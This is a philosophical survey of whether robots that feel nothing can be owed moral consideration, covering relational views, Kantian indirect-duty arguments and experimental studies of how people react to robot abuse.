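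The French philosopher François Kammerer goes further than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), he assumes that the mind is wholly physical and argues that consciousness is then probably less important for ethics than it seems when people attend to their own experience. He concludes that ethics should move away from sentience altogether. Many people who agree with him about the mind will reject this conclusion, because a severe pain does not seem any less bad once they learn that it is a process in the brain, and they are probably more certain that it is bad than they are of any theory of consciousness. Even if Kammerer is right, he has only removed a reason for excluding robots from moral concern. To give a reason for including them, he would still have to say which of the states that a machine can have without feeling matter morally.

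More philosophers have taken up this question in the last few years. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which is about AI systems stipulated to experience nothing, lists a number of them. Ladak concluded in 2024 that systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing with or without consciousness. Bradley and Saad find it plausible that an AI system could matter morally even if it were incapable of consciousness. Others require more than desires. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) includes among the possible grounds robust agency, which means pursuing goals using further abilities, such as reflecting on those goals and assessing oneself rationally. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey, also mentions self-respect and freedom.

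If a desire is any state that leads a thing to bring something about, then a thermostat wants the room to be at twenty degrees. The extra requirement of complex goals or reflection is meant to exclude such devices, but it also excludes the robot dog, which has no plans and cannot reflect on anything.

A manufacturer could put a language agent inside a robot dog, and the dog might then qualify. But the agent would qualify equally well on a server, without a body that people could kick or pity. Treating it well would mean letting it achieve its goals. A kick would wrong it only by interfering with those goals, which could include not being kicked if the manufacturer had given it that goal.

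### Things worth keeping for their own sake

Someone might accept that a robot dog has no interests and still feel that it deserves not to be kicked. Many people feel something similar about paintings. When a vandal slashes a great painting, it is natural to say that he has destroyed something worth preserving for its own sake, as well as depriving people of the pleasure of seeing it.

Philosophers call this kind of value final value. A thing has it if it is worth having or preserving as an end, not merely as a means. The value need not come from the thing's own qualities. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. It may look ordinary, but people could reasonably value it for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it.

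Philosophers dispute whether things could have this value if nobody were there to appreciate them. In 1903, G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. No one would ever see either world. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Feinberg would have disagreed, since he held that mere things have value only as objects of somebody's interest.

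Even if Moore was right, nobody has wronged the painting, so it can have final value without moral status. Basl also separates the two ideas. He denies that we need to care about the welfare of present machines, but says he is not denying that they have intrinsic value.

Some robots may well have final value. The robot face Kismet went to the MIT Museum, and there would be something wrong with melting it down for scrap. Laws that protect historic buildings already recognise this sort of value. But a mass-produced robot dog has no more of it than an ordinary toaster, and much less than the first electric toaster ever sold.

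The philosopher Luciano Floridi extends moral value more widely in his "information ethics". Harris and Anthis describe it as the view that every entity has intrinsic moral value simply because we can regard it as a body of information. This view covers toasters and hammers as well as the robot dog.

Final value is also a reason not to destroy something, which is different from a reason not to be cruel to it. If the man in the garage kicks his robot dog without leaving a mark, the dog is worth as much as before. Yet the people upset by the video of the Boston Dynamics robot disliked seeing someone kick it, and were not worried that it would lose value.

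### The relational view

Mark Coeckelbergh, in a 2010 paper, and David Gunkel, in a series of books and articles, think that the question of what a thing is owed should start with how people relate to it, rather than with what it is like, as the arguments so far have done.

Schröder sets out Coeckelbergh's three doubts about basing moral standing on a thing's properties. First, philosophers have proposed sentience, life, reason, agency and several other properties, and they are not close to agreeing on the right one. Second, even if they agreed on sentience, nobody could establish beyond doubt that another being has it. Third, it is hard to see how to draw a sharp boundary between the kinds of thing that have the property and the kinds that lack it, since nature does not seem to provide one.

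The doubts about detection and boundaries are serious for a lobster but matter much less for the robot dog, since everyone in the debate accepts that it feels nothing and it is nowhere near the boundary. The disagreement about which property counts remains, but the relational view leads to a similar disagreement about relationships. People own robots, use them, grow fond of them and get bored with them. A relationalist has to say which of these counts, how to tell whether somebody's fondness is real, and how much fondness is enough.

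Coeckelbergh draws on the anthropologist Tim Ingold, who describes living beings and things as points in a web of relationships from which they cannot really be separated. Coeckelbergh writes that we should not picture moral standing as "a kind of moral backpack attached to the entity". In his view, people are already living with a robot in some way, and they come to treat it as something that matters through that shared life. They never begin by neutrally listing its properties and then deciding what they owe it. Gunkel takes a similar idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who holds that we have to respond to another before we know what the other is. Harris and Anthis found that 23 of the 294 works they reviewed rely mainly on this approach, and they count Coeckelbergh and Gunkel among the most influential writers in the field.

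One clear advantage of the relational view over theories based on functions or final value is that it distinguishes the robot dog from the toaster, because people grow attached to robot dogs but rarely to toasters. A child who has seen *The Brave Little Toaster*, a 1987 cartoon about household appliances that go looking for their owner, might grow attached to a toaster, and a relationalist could then make an exception for that toaster.

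The case of a man who kicks his robot dog alone in his garage is harder, because he does not relate to it as a companion. If his own attitude determines whether the robot has standing, it has none, and his indifference makes it permissible to kick it. If other people's attitudes to robot dogs count instead, he may not kick it. But those people will never find out, and it is not obvious why their fondness for their own robots should create a duty to his.

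### Objections to the relational view

A company that wants people to grow attached to its robot can give it large eyes and a soft voice and make it seem sad when they leave. If attachment creates moral standing, these design choices give the company's own product a moral claim on its customers, and perhaps legal protection.

Relationalists could reply that people have done the same with dogs, which they bred over thousands of years partly for company, and nobody thinks this weakens a man's duties to his dog. But a dog can also suffer, so its claim does not depend on its appeal. Relationalists might instead set aside attachments that rest on deception. They would then have to say what the customer has been deceived about, and the most likely answer is what the robot is really like, which would make their account depend on the robot's properties after all.

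The view also seems to leave the unloved without protection. A stray dog or a hermit may have nobody who is fond of them, but hurting them is just as wrong. Societies have also related to enslaved people as property. If standing came from actual relationships, it would be hard to say that those societies were mistaken about whom they could wrong.

Gunkel's side can reply that defenders of slavery also appealed to properties, claiming that the people they enslaved lacked reason or some other quality that mattered. So tests based on properties have not been a reliable protection either. This is true, but opponents of slavery could answer that those claims were false, and someone who relied only on relationships could not have given that answer.

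Coeckelbergh can say that he asks how we *should* relate to other beings, not how we do. On this view, the slave-owner relates to people wrongly. This is a much better theory, but it needs a reason why one way of relating to someone is better than another. The first reason most people would give is that the other person can suffer or has plans for his own life.

A more modest version avoids the difficulty. DeGrazia mentions, but rejects, models on which moral status depends on an individual's relationships as well as its properties. On such a model, the stray dog and the hermit have protection because they can feel, and something that can't feel can gain protection through a relationship. A defender of robots should probably prefer this version, but would still have to explain how affection makes it possible to wrong something that couldn't be wronged before. People's affection for the Taj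 Mahal gives them reasons to look after it, but still nothing is good or bad for the building itself.

Another objection, made by the Norwegian researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra in 2021, is that relationalism still puts human beings at the centre of ethics, because it makes a robot's standing depend on how they relate to it. Relationalists often present their view as a way of getting beyond such anthropocentrism, but Sætra called it "neo-anthropocentric".

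One reply is that this is true of any human ethics, since we can only use human judgment to decide what a bat is owed. But the people who make a judgment need not be what it is about. When somebody decides that burning a bat is wrong, the reason is the bat's pain, which would still be a reason if everyone found bats disgusting. On the relational view, by contrast, whether a judgment about a robot is correct depends largely on how people feel about the robot.

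The same difficulty appears when an owner tries to act on the view. Suppose his affection for his robot dog gives it a standing of its own, and he wants to treat it well. He could find out what a real dog enjoys and what hurts it, but the robot is no more comfortable on a cushion than on a concrete floor, and it isn't lonely in its box. He can only go by what he and other people would find fitting, such as speaking to it kindly or not leaving it out in the rain. It is then hard to distinguish a duty to the robot from a duty to the people whose feelings decide what the duty is.

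## The argument that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people

A man who kicks a robot dog may come to treat people worse. If so, he owes it to those people, or perhaps to himself, not to kick the robot, even if nobody owes a robot anything. Darling took this idea from Kant.

### Kant on dogs and crystals

In his lectures on ethics, Kant described a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to be useful. Kant thought the man does the dog no wrong, because people have duties only to beings that can reason, and a dog can't. But he also thought the man damages his own humane feelings, which he ought to show to other people. In the translation that Flattery quotes, "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

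Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, notes that the idea that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people goes back to ancient times, and that William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751) made it very popular. In the engravings, which Kant mentioned to his students, a boy who tortures a dog grows up to be a murderer.

The lectures survive only in students' notes. Kant published his own account in section 17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). There he writes that cruelty to animals dulls a person's compassion for their suffering, and so gradually weakens a natural disposition that helps him behave morally towards other people. Kant allowed people to slaughter animals painlessly, or work them hard within their strength. But he condemned agonising experiments that served only speculation when there was another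 way to find out, and he thought that people should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service.

The same section also condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, such as crystals and plants. Kant thought that a person who destroys them loses the ability to love something without wanting to use it, rather than compassion, since these things cannot suffer. This feeling is not itself moral, in Kant's view, but it prepares people to be moral.

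Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, contrasts Kant's 1797 view with what he had said in his lectures. There Kant told his students not to destroy things that were still useful, solely because somebody else might need them. By 1797 his reason for sparing a crystal was its beauty, and people owed this duty to themselves.

The passage on crystals matters for robots because it shows that Kant recognised duties about things that feel nothing, so a Kantian argument need not be limited to sentient beings. But neither what he says about crystals nor what he says about animals fits a robot dog, which is not a beautiful thing in nature and has no suffering for its owner to feel compassion for. If kicking it weakens anything in its owner, it must be the owner's response to *apparent* suffering. Kant did not discuss that response, so writers who apply his argument to robots have to supply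 this step themselves.

Writers on robots also tend to take only part of what Kant said. Baranzke points out that he placed section 17 among the "perfect" duties to oneself, which are strict and, he thought, fundamental to all the others, and not among duties to other people. She considers the argument that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people rather weak because it depends on a fact. If mistreating animals proved to have no effect on how people treat each other, the argument would give no reason against it. Svoboda, in *Duties Regarding Nature*, also thinks the traditional reading of Kant is mistaken. Writers on robots can have a good argument without getting Kant right, but the version most of them use has the weakness Baranzke describes.

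### The argument in three steps

Flattery states the argument for robots as follows:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat other people badly.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat other people badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Treating a robot badly, in his sense, means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. Kicking a robot dog across a garage counts, but changing its battery doesn't. His claim is about most people, since habits vary. He assumes without argument that people ought to avoid what makes them treat others badly, and he allows that other considerations can outweigh this duty. An engineer who shoves a hospital robot to test whether it could fall on a patient presumably has a good enough reason.

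The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises allow. The argument begins with people who *regularly* mistreat robots, but ends with a duty not to mistreat them at all. If a hundred kicks have an effect but one doesn't, it follows only that people shouldn't make a habit of it. One could reply that a habit consists of single acts, and that a man who excuses each kick will end up with the habit. This is a sensible reason for a personal rule, as it is for someone giving up smoking. But it makes any one kick a small matter, and criminal law usually punishes single acts.

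The argument depends mainly on carry-over, which means that how someone treats robots changes how they treat people. Flattery explains how this might happen. When somebody cries out in pain, most people automatically want to stop whatever is hurting him. They need such reactions because they can't deliberate about every encounter with another person. A robot dog that yelps and limps may set off the same reaction. A man who keeps kicking it has to suppress what he feels, and if he does this often enough, the feeling may weaken or disappear. He may then feel less when his small son cries, and treat the boy worse.

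For this to happen, robots must set off the reaction, suppressing it must weaken it, it must be the same reaction that restrains people from hurting each other, and people must behave worse without it. There is fairly good evidence that robots set off some such reaction, including the anger over the video of Spot. The other three conditions are much less certain, and Flattery says he knows of no study showing that people who treat robots badly treat other people badly as a result.

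It is also not obvious that suppressing a reaction to apparent suffering in one setting weakens it in others. Surgeons learn to cut into people without flinching, and nurses learn to give injections to screaming toddlers, yet nobody expects them to be cruel at home. Their reaction seems to survive outside work. A defender of the argument could reply that the surgeon keeps her cutting separate from the rest of her life because she does it to help her patient, whereas the man who kicks a robot in his garage has no such purpose. This is plausible, but it is a guess about psychology.

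### Animals suffer and robots do not

In 2009 David Levy, who writes about relationships between people and robots, argued that animal rights are a poor model for robot rights because animals can feel pain and robots can't. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio later made the same argument and, according to the University of Bergen, concluded that people should be cautious about comparing robots with animals. Levy still wanted robots to have rights, because he worried about the example adults set. Children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to think they can treat people the same way.

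Flattery replies that an animal's pain was never the reason for Kant's conclusion. Kant accepted that dogs feel pain and still denied that we have duties to them. He was concerned about the effect on the man, which depends on how the dog seems to the man.

Suppose a man kicks a stray dog every morning on his way to work and never finds out that it is a very realistic robot. If kicking a real stray would have hardened him, then kicking the robot has hardened him too, because he saw, heard and believed the same things. So the reply succeeds. A real dog's pain is a further reason not to kick it, and most people would say it is the main one, but the argument about human habits does not depend on that pain.

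But this man has been deceived. The man in the garage knows that his dog is a machine, which may change how kicking it affects him.

### People who know that it is a machine

Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, argues that it matters whether we believe the thing being mistreated can feel. We believe that an animal cries out because it is in pain, and that a robot does not. Someone used to smashing robots is used to smashing things he thinks cannot feel, so he won't necessarily find it easier to hurt something he thinks can. For example, children who see their father hit his laptop when it crashes are unlikely to conclude that they may hit their sister.

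Sweeney has also proposed a theory of why people pity robots, which she calls "fictional dualism": a social robot is a mechanical object onto which people project an imagined character. The makers of Paro, a robotic seal, encourage people to imagine a character through the way it moves, looks, sounds and feels to the touch, and the people who stroke it make up the rest. When a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under the sofa, its owner may feel much as he did when his gerbil got stuck in its tube, but he is imagining that the vacuum cleaner wants to get out. Sweeney thinks that nobody can harm either the machine, which only appears to be an agent, or the fictional character.

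Sweeney compares pity for a robot with what people feel at the cinema. They may leave in tears and laugh about it a few minutes later, because they know nobody was really hurt. A few characters stay with them longer, but people don't make decisions about their own lives out of sympathy for somebody in a film.

Flattery answers the objection about belief by arguing that our automatic reactions are not very sensitive to our beliefs, as the anger over Spot suggests. If a man believes that a robot cannot feel but still reacts as though it can, he has to suppress that reaction to mistreat it, and the suppression causes the damage.

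This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people who know a robot is a machine have no reaction to suppress. Sweeney, however, accepts that they can feel strongly about it, just as they can about a character in a film. She argues that the feeling does not spread into the rest of their lives. To refute her, Flattery would need evidence that people who suppress their pity for robots end up with less pity for other people, not just evidence that they pity robots.

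Sweeney needs evidence too, because whether feelings about robots stay within the fiction is also a question of fact. The cinema is not a very close comparison, because the audience hurt no one and can feel as sorry as they like, whereas the man in the garage is doing the kicking and carries on despite what he feels. An actor who plays a torturer every night for a year, or someone who plays violent video games, would be a better comparison. Sweeney discusses the games at length and thinks an expert player is no more emotionally ready to shoot a real person than a beginner is. Researchers disagree about how such games affect people.

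One common defence of video games is that using a controller is nothing like firing a gun, so getting better at one doesn't make a player better at the other. Sweeney admits that this defence works less well for robots, because kicking a robot is a lot like kicking a person. But she argues that it wouldn't feel the same. A robot has no sweat, blood or warmth, and its arm doesn't give when someone grabs it, so fighting one is more like fighting a standard lamp. Even if engineers eventually make robots that feel just like people to the touch, she thinks an emotional difference could remain, as long as the attacker believed that he was causing no pain. The disagreement is therefore again about how much difference this belief makes.

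Sweeney also suggests that hitting robots could be a safe way to let off aggression. This possibility complicates the case for acting before the evidence is in. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, would require respectful treatment of things without moral standing if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. But there is also some chance that a ban on hitting robots would make people treat each other worse, by taking away a harmless outlet, so Anderson's rule would count against the ban as well as for it.

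### What the act represents

In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered whether men who rape robots made to look like women would be more likely to rape women. He thought this claim made sense only if raping the robot represents raping a woman, because one act cannot advertise another without referring to it. Sparrow was to some extent defending a version of the argument from carry-over, but Flattery points out that someone could turn his idea into a general objection to it. If mistreating robots affects how we treat people only when it represents mistreating people, then a man who thinks of robots as scrap can smash them without becoming more likely to mistreat people.

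Suppose two engineers spend their days kicking the same robot dog to test its balance. One thinks only about the test, but winces every time the dog yelps. The other pretends the dog is his old boss, and enjoys it. On Sparrow's principle, only the engineer with the grudge is at risk of becoming worse to people. On Flattery's account, the one who winces is at risk because he is suppressing a moral reaction, while the one with the grudge may not be, since he may feel no reluctance that he has to suppress. Most people would probably worry more about the engineer with the grudge, which suggests Sparrow's principle captures something Flattery's account leaves out.

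Flattery replies that people who mistreat lifelike robots either represent living beings unconsciously or do not represent them at all. If they do so unconsciously, anyone who smashes a humanlike robot meets Sparrow's condition, even if they consciously think of the robot as scrap. If they don't represent living beings at all, Flattery thinks the principle must be false, because people have moral reactions to robots anyway.

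Flattery is right that unconscious representation would make Sparrow's principle harmless to his own argument, but the rest of his reply doesn't show that the principle is false. The principle concerns whether what we do to robots changes what we do to people. Someone could wince at a robot's cry without the robot representing anybody, and never treat people any differently. To refute the principle, Flattery would need an example of someone who came to treat people worse even though the robot had represented nobody. He doesn't have one, so he has to wait for evidence here too.

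The principle also makes the argument harder to apply to robot animals. If a robot dog represents anything, it presumably represents a dog. Kicking it might make a man crueller to dogs, which might in turn make him crueller to people, but the argument then depends on two effects instead of one. Flattery can avoid this if the same reaction responds to anything that cries out, including a robot, a dog or a child. Anderson thinks the Kantian argument gets stronger the more closely a machine resembles a human being, which seems right on either account.

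### Protecting robots for people's sake

Some critics say that these protections are not really rights. In 2010 Coeckelbergh wrote that our reason for giving something moral consideration should come at least partly from the thing itself, not only from our own wellbeing or status. John-Stewart Gordon thought the argument had a "great weakness" because the robot has no moral claim under it. Gunkel objected that Darling wants to protect robots for our sake, which keeps human beings at the centre and "instrumentalizes others".

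Arthur Schopenhauer had made a similar complaint in the nineteenth century. Baranzke quotes him as saying that Kant turns animals into a "pathological phantom for the purpose of practicing sympathy for human beings". This is a serious complaint about Kant's view of animals, because a dog's pain seems to be a reason to pity the dog, whether or not the pity benefits any human, and Kant gives that pain no weight of its own.

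This complaint is much weaker when applied to robots, because if a robot feels nothing, protecting it for people's sake doesn't overlook any pain. Flattery similarly replies that robots are not "others" in any morally relevant sense, so there is nothing wrong with treating them as a means to protect people. His reply succeeds as long as moral status depends on sentience. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel deny that it does, but this is a disagreement about moral status in general and doesn't reveal a flaw in Flattery's argument. Coeckelbergh may not oppose the indirect argument much anyway, since Flattery lists a 2021 paper of his among those that defend it at least to some extent.

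The critics have a point about the word "rights". Flattery uses it for any protection or assurance that a community gives, including a scholar's right to have people call her "Doctor" at university events. In Hohfeld's stricter terms, the robot would have no claim, because the owner would owe his duty to the people he might otherwise treat badly. But the argument works just as well if we call the result a protection.

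### What the argument protects

If the argument is sound, it protects a robot from cruelty, not just from damage. A kick that leaves no mark on a robot dog would be as bad as one that breaks its leg, provided the dog yelps as pitifully. Shredding switched-off robot dogs at a recycling plant has little effect on anyone's moral reactions. This makes the argument better suited to Darling's purpose than one based on the robot's functions.

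The argument supports protecting robots in private as well as in public, but only against habitual mistreatment. If kicking his robot dog alone in the garage hardens a man, his family may suffer for it. The argument gives a hermit who will never meet another person no reason to stop mistreating robots.

Flattery's mechanism also gives an odd reason to condemn a man who kicks a robot dog reluctantly but not one who feels nothing when it yelps, since the second man has no reaction to wear away. Flattery partly answers this. He grants that some people are cruel to both animals and human beings because they already lack empathy, but he thinks cruelty to animals may entrench that lack, and that the same would apply to robots. That may be true, but it also needs evidence.

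The argument is more convincing when children are watching. They are still forming their habits, and a small child may not be sure that the robot dog feels nothing. This weakens Sweeney's objection, which relies on people knowing that the robot is not in pain. A robot dog is also more likely than a crashing laptop to remind a child of something alive. Sweeney thinks that people should discourage such behaviour, though not necessarily by law. She says that teaching a child to destroy all her teddies "in a series of sacrificial ceremonies" is legal but is not good parenting.

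According to this argument, a man has a reason not to kick his neighbour's robot dog that does not depend on its being her property, so he would still have that reason if she gave him permission.

A toaster has no face and doesn't cry out, so a person can smash it without suppressing any pity. Judging by the notes from his lectures, Kant would still have objected to smashing a working toaster, because somebody else could have used it. That objection applies equally to a working robot dog. Flattery's argument gives a reason to treat the two differently, because only the robot dog behaves as if it were in pain.

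For the same reason, the argument doesn't protect washing machines or the robots in car factories. Robot vacuum cleaners are a less clear case, since some people treat them as pets. But people can choose to treat almost anything as a pet, as many did with rocks in the 1970s. Flattery distinguishes this voluntary game from the involuntary reaction to something that seems to feel. The argument depends on the involuntary reaction, not on the machine's intelligence, so it gives a stronger reason to protect a cheap toy that whimpers when someone drops it than a computer that can beat anyone at chess.

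## What the evidence shows about people who see or commit robot abuse

The argument that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people requires that people pity robots they believe feel nothing, and that overriding this pity makes them treat other people worse. Researchers have studied this pity for almost twenty years and have found it repeatedly, though often in small or flawed experiments. They know much less about whether overriding it changes how people treat each other.

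### Stories about damaged robots

In the summer of 2015, somebody in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot with a plastic bucket for a body, which Canadian researchers had sent to hitchhike across the United States. Strangers mourned it online. Earlier that year, the video of a Boston Dynamics employee kicking Spot had upset viewers. Darling saw a similar reaction at a workshop where she gave people small robotic dinosaurs called Pleos. According to YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), the participants named the robots and played with them, but most hesitated when she then asked them to torture and kill the robots.

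These stories show that some people react this way, but not how many, because people who aren't bothered by a smashed robot don't usually write in to say so. The workshop had no comparison group, and YES! Magazine says that Darling couldn't draw definitive conclusions from it. People might hesitate just as long before smashing a camera they had been enjoying, especially with others watching. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster et al. raise a further doubt about the videos, asking whether watching a routine test is enough to make people see a robot as having a mind, or whether this happens only in anecdotes and in company demonstrations designed to produce it.

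### Hitting robots and switching them off

In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues gave 25 Dutch students a torch and a Microbug, a cheap crawling robot that follows light. Each student played with the robot for three minutes while a computer supposedly assessed its intelligence. The robot always failed the assessment. The experimenter then gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot immediately, before it could pass its genes on to the next generation of robots. If the student objected, the experimenter repeated the instruction, stopping only after three refusals in a row.

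All 25 robots were damaged, two of them only slightly. Robots that followed the light well received 3.4 blows on average, while robots that the researchers had adjusted to wander about received 9.6. Several students seemed to feel bad about it. One called the robot "the poor boy", and another said "This is inhumane!"

The number of blows is an unreliable measure of mercy, because a student who wants to get it over with may hit the robot once, very hard, while a reluctant one may tap it ten times. The women hit their robots more often than the men did but broke them into fewer pieces, which fits reluctant tapping, although the difference in the number of blows could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also planned to time how long each student hesitated, which would have been a better measure, but the camera recorded no sound.

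A second experiment from the same year did measure hesitation. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play Mastermind, a colour-guessing game, with iCat, a robot that can smile and frown. The participants knew they would have to switch iCat off afterwards, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the time came, iCat begged them not to. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

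Every participant switched the iCat robot off. Those who had played with a clever, polite iCat took 34.5 seconds on average to do so, and those who had played with a stupid, pushy one took 11.8. But the researchers could use the results of only 38 of the 49 participants, and only eight of those 38 had met the clever, polite robot. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the figures. Some participants may also have been waiting out of habit for the robot to finish speaking.

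The best of these experiments is in Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They showed 101 people a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that scuttles like an insect. The robot moved about for some participants and lay still for others. About a third of the participants then read about a friendly bug called Frank whose favourite colour was red. Another third read about an "object" that had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The experimenter then handed each person a mallet and told them to strike the robot.

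People who had read nothing hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who had read about Frank and 6.1 for those who had read the other story. Whether the toy moved made no overall difference, which fits poorly with Darling's view that people respond strongly to things that move by themselves. She and her co-authors suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements fell short of what the stories had led people to expect. The stories had a clear effect only when the toy lay still, where people hesitated for 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without one.

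Someone might hesitate only because the robot looks expensive. To check for this, Darling and colleagues gave everyone a standard empathy questionnaire. People who scored high on compassion for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds, and people who scored low hesitated for 3.6. If everyone had been thinking about the price, compassion should have made little difference. Compassionate people might also be slower to break other people's belongings, but the result is still good evidence that at least some of the hesitation was pity.

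People also seem to feel guiltier about mistreating a robot when it behaves as if it is in pain. Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student whose research appears in heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*, found this by having people shake a robot that sometimes made pitiful noises and sometimes did not. This supports treating a yelping robot dog differently from a toaster.

People can feel this pity and still do as they are told. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% went up to the maximum. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu repeated the experiment with a robot as the victim. All twenty participants gave it the strongest shock, although they sympathised with it. Bartneck and Hu conclude that people are less concerned about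 abusing robots than about abusing people.

Participants who went ahead despite feeling reluctant were doing what Flattery thinks hardens people, although only for a few minutes. The students with the hammers reported no serious ill effects when the researchers asked afterwards. But an experiment could make people less kind without upsetting them, and they might not notice the change.

### Watching someone else hurt a robot

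In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people one video of somebody playing with a Pleo and another of somebody torturing it. They report that the torture video produced more physical arousal and more negative feelings, and that viewers expressed concern for the robot. Some viewers had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, but this made no difference. So people may not need to be attached to a robot to pity it, although ten minutes is probably too short to form an attachment.

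A 2013 conference press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots*, reports that 40 people watched the dinosaur videos. It also describes a second experiment, in which 14 people lay in a brain scanner and watched videos of someone being affectionate or violent towards a human, a robot and an inanimate object. Affection towards the human and towards the robot produced similar activity in brain regions associated with emotion. During the violent videos, however, the scans suggested that viewers felt more concern for the human. The sample was very small, and similar brain activity does not show that viewers felt the same thing for the robot as for the human.

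Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, used 16 video clips to compare participants' reactions to the same abuse when the victim was a human and when it was a robot. They found no significant difference in how moral the behaviour seemed, which is surprising given the results of the scans and the electric shocks. Perhaps viewers were judging the attacker, who looks vicious whether he is hitting a human or a robot. Viewers may also have judged the two kinds of abuse differently without the study detecting it.

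What people believe about the robots they pity matters, because someone who half suspects that a Pleo is in pain has an ordinary reason to object to its mistreatment. The most direct evidence comes from comments that participants wrote in two recent studies, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

Both papers describe 201 people with the same average age, the same numbers of men and women, and the same average anger. They almost certainly report a single experiment, so the second paper does not confirm the first. Each participant watched one of three clips, about 35 seconds long. In one, a person pulled the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people kicked and pushed a robot that walked on two feet, or hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid one. The averages were as follows, with higher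 numbers meaning more of whatever was measured:

| Robot in the clip | How human it seemed | Anger reported | Guilt reported | Angry expressions on webcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-footed | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Participants were clearly angrier about the two-footed robot and the humanoid than about the spider robot. The evidence on guilt is weaker, because the difference between the humanoid and the spider could be due to chance. Participants found the two-footed robot the eeriest of the three but were still angry on its behalf.

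The robot's shape may not explain the anger, though. The people in the two-footed and humanoid clips laughed as they attacked the robots, and the jeering may have angered viewers. Nobody watched a clip without abuse, so there is no baseline for how irritated people get when they watch a robot video for a researcher. The 2025 paper also calls the humanoid robot four-legged when it discusses what people wrote about it, so it is hard to be sure what they were reacting to.

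The written comments are more useful for the argument than the averages. "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings," one participant wrote. Another, who had watched the spider lose its legs, wrote: "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." These people knew they had the reaction and still denied that the robot could feel. Others felt nothing, and Yang and colleagues don't say how many were in each group. Still, the comments support Flattery's view that people's reactions don't depend much on their beliefs.

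### Whether the effect carries over to people

No published experiment appears to have had people mistreat a robot and then measured how they treat other people. Several experiments published since 2024 come close, but they measure the effects of dealing with machines in general, without isolating the effect of abusing them.

The largest study is by Harrell and Traeger (2025), who published their plans in advance and ran two experiments with a total of 4,171 people. Participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner, and the researchers told them whether that partner was a human or a bot (a computer program). People cooperated less with bots, and then also cooperated less with a new human partner. How the first partner behaved also mattered.

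This is good evidence that dealing with machines can change how people treat each other, which Sweeney's comparison with the cinema might lead readers to doubt. But it gives little support to a law against robot abuse, because the participants had only dealt with a bot, not hurt one, and still became less cooperative. If that is the problem, the remedy would be to spend less time with bots, since protecting them from cruelty would not change the effect.

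*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) reports two more experiments, whose main finding is in the title. These too are about contact with a machine rather than abuse of one, so a participant could be polite to the bot and still judge the next person harshly.

Defenders of robots should worry more about a finding by Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics that people become more likely to mistreat real people the more humanlike their machines seem (LSE, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*). Kim's explanation is that when a machine seems to have emotions and social skills, people start to see human beings as more like machines, and so as less deserving of care. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five main experiments, some about humanoid robots and others about customer-service chatbots. The first examined 195 people's willingness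 to mistreat human employees.

If Kim is right, encouraging people to think of robots as having feelings could make them treat each other worse. A rule against kicking robot dogs might have this effect if people took it to mean that robot dogs can suffer. This is a guess, because Kim did not study such rules. A legislature could also explain that the rule existed for people's sake. Still, the experiments show that carry-over could be a reason against protecting robots as well as a reason for it.

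Other research is about bystanders, such as the children who watch a man kick his robot dog. Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University in South Korea studied customers who see someone mistreat a service robot. Willing (2025) reports in *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* that Gong found these customers may come to regard the behaviour as normal or may respond with empathy. Seeing the same kick could therefore make one bystander more likely to mistreat robots and another less likely. Gong told Willing that customers' treatment of robots "may generalize to how they treat human staff", but this is his conjecture.

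Technology companies have already acted on a similar conjecture. After people complained that voice assistants, many of which have female voices, replied too meekly to insults and sexual demands, the companies made them more assertive. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) examines the assumptions behind this concern, including the idea that a meek assistant encourages people to be abusive. A company may have other good reasons not to sell a product that plays along with sexual harassment, so the change doesn't show that the companies had evidence of carry-over.

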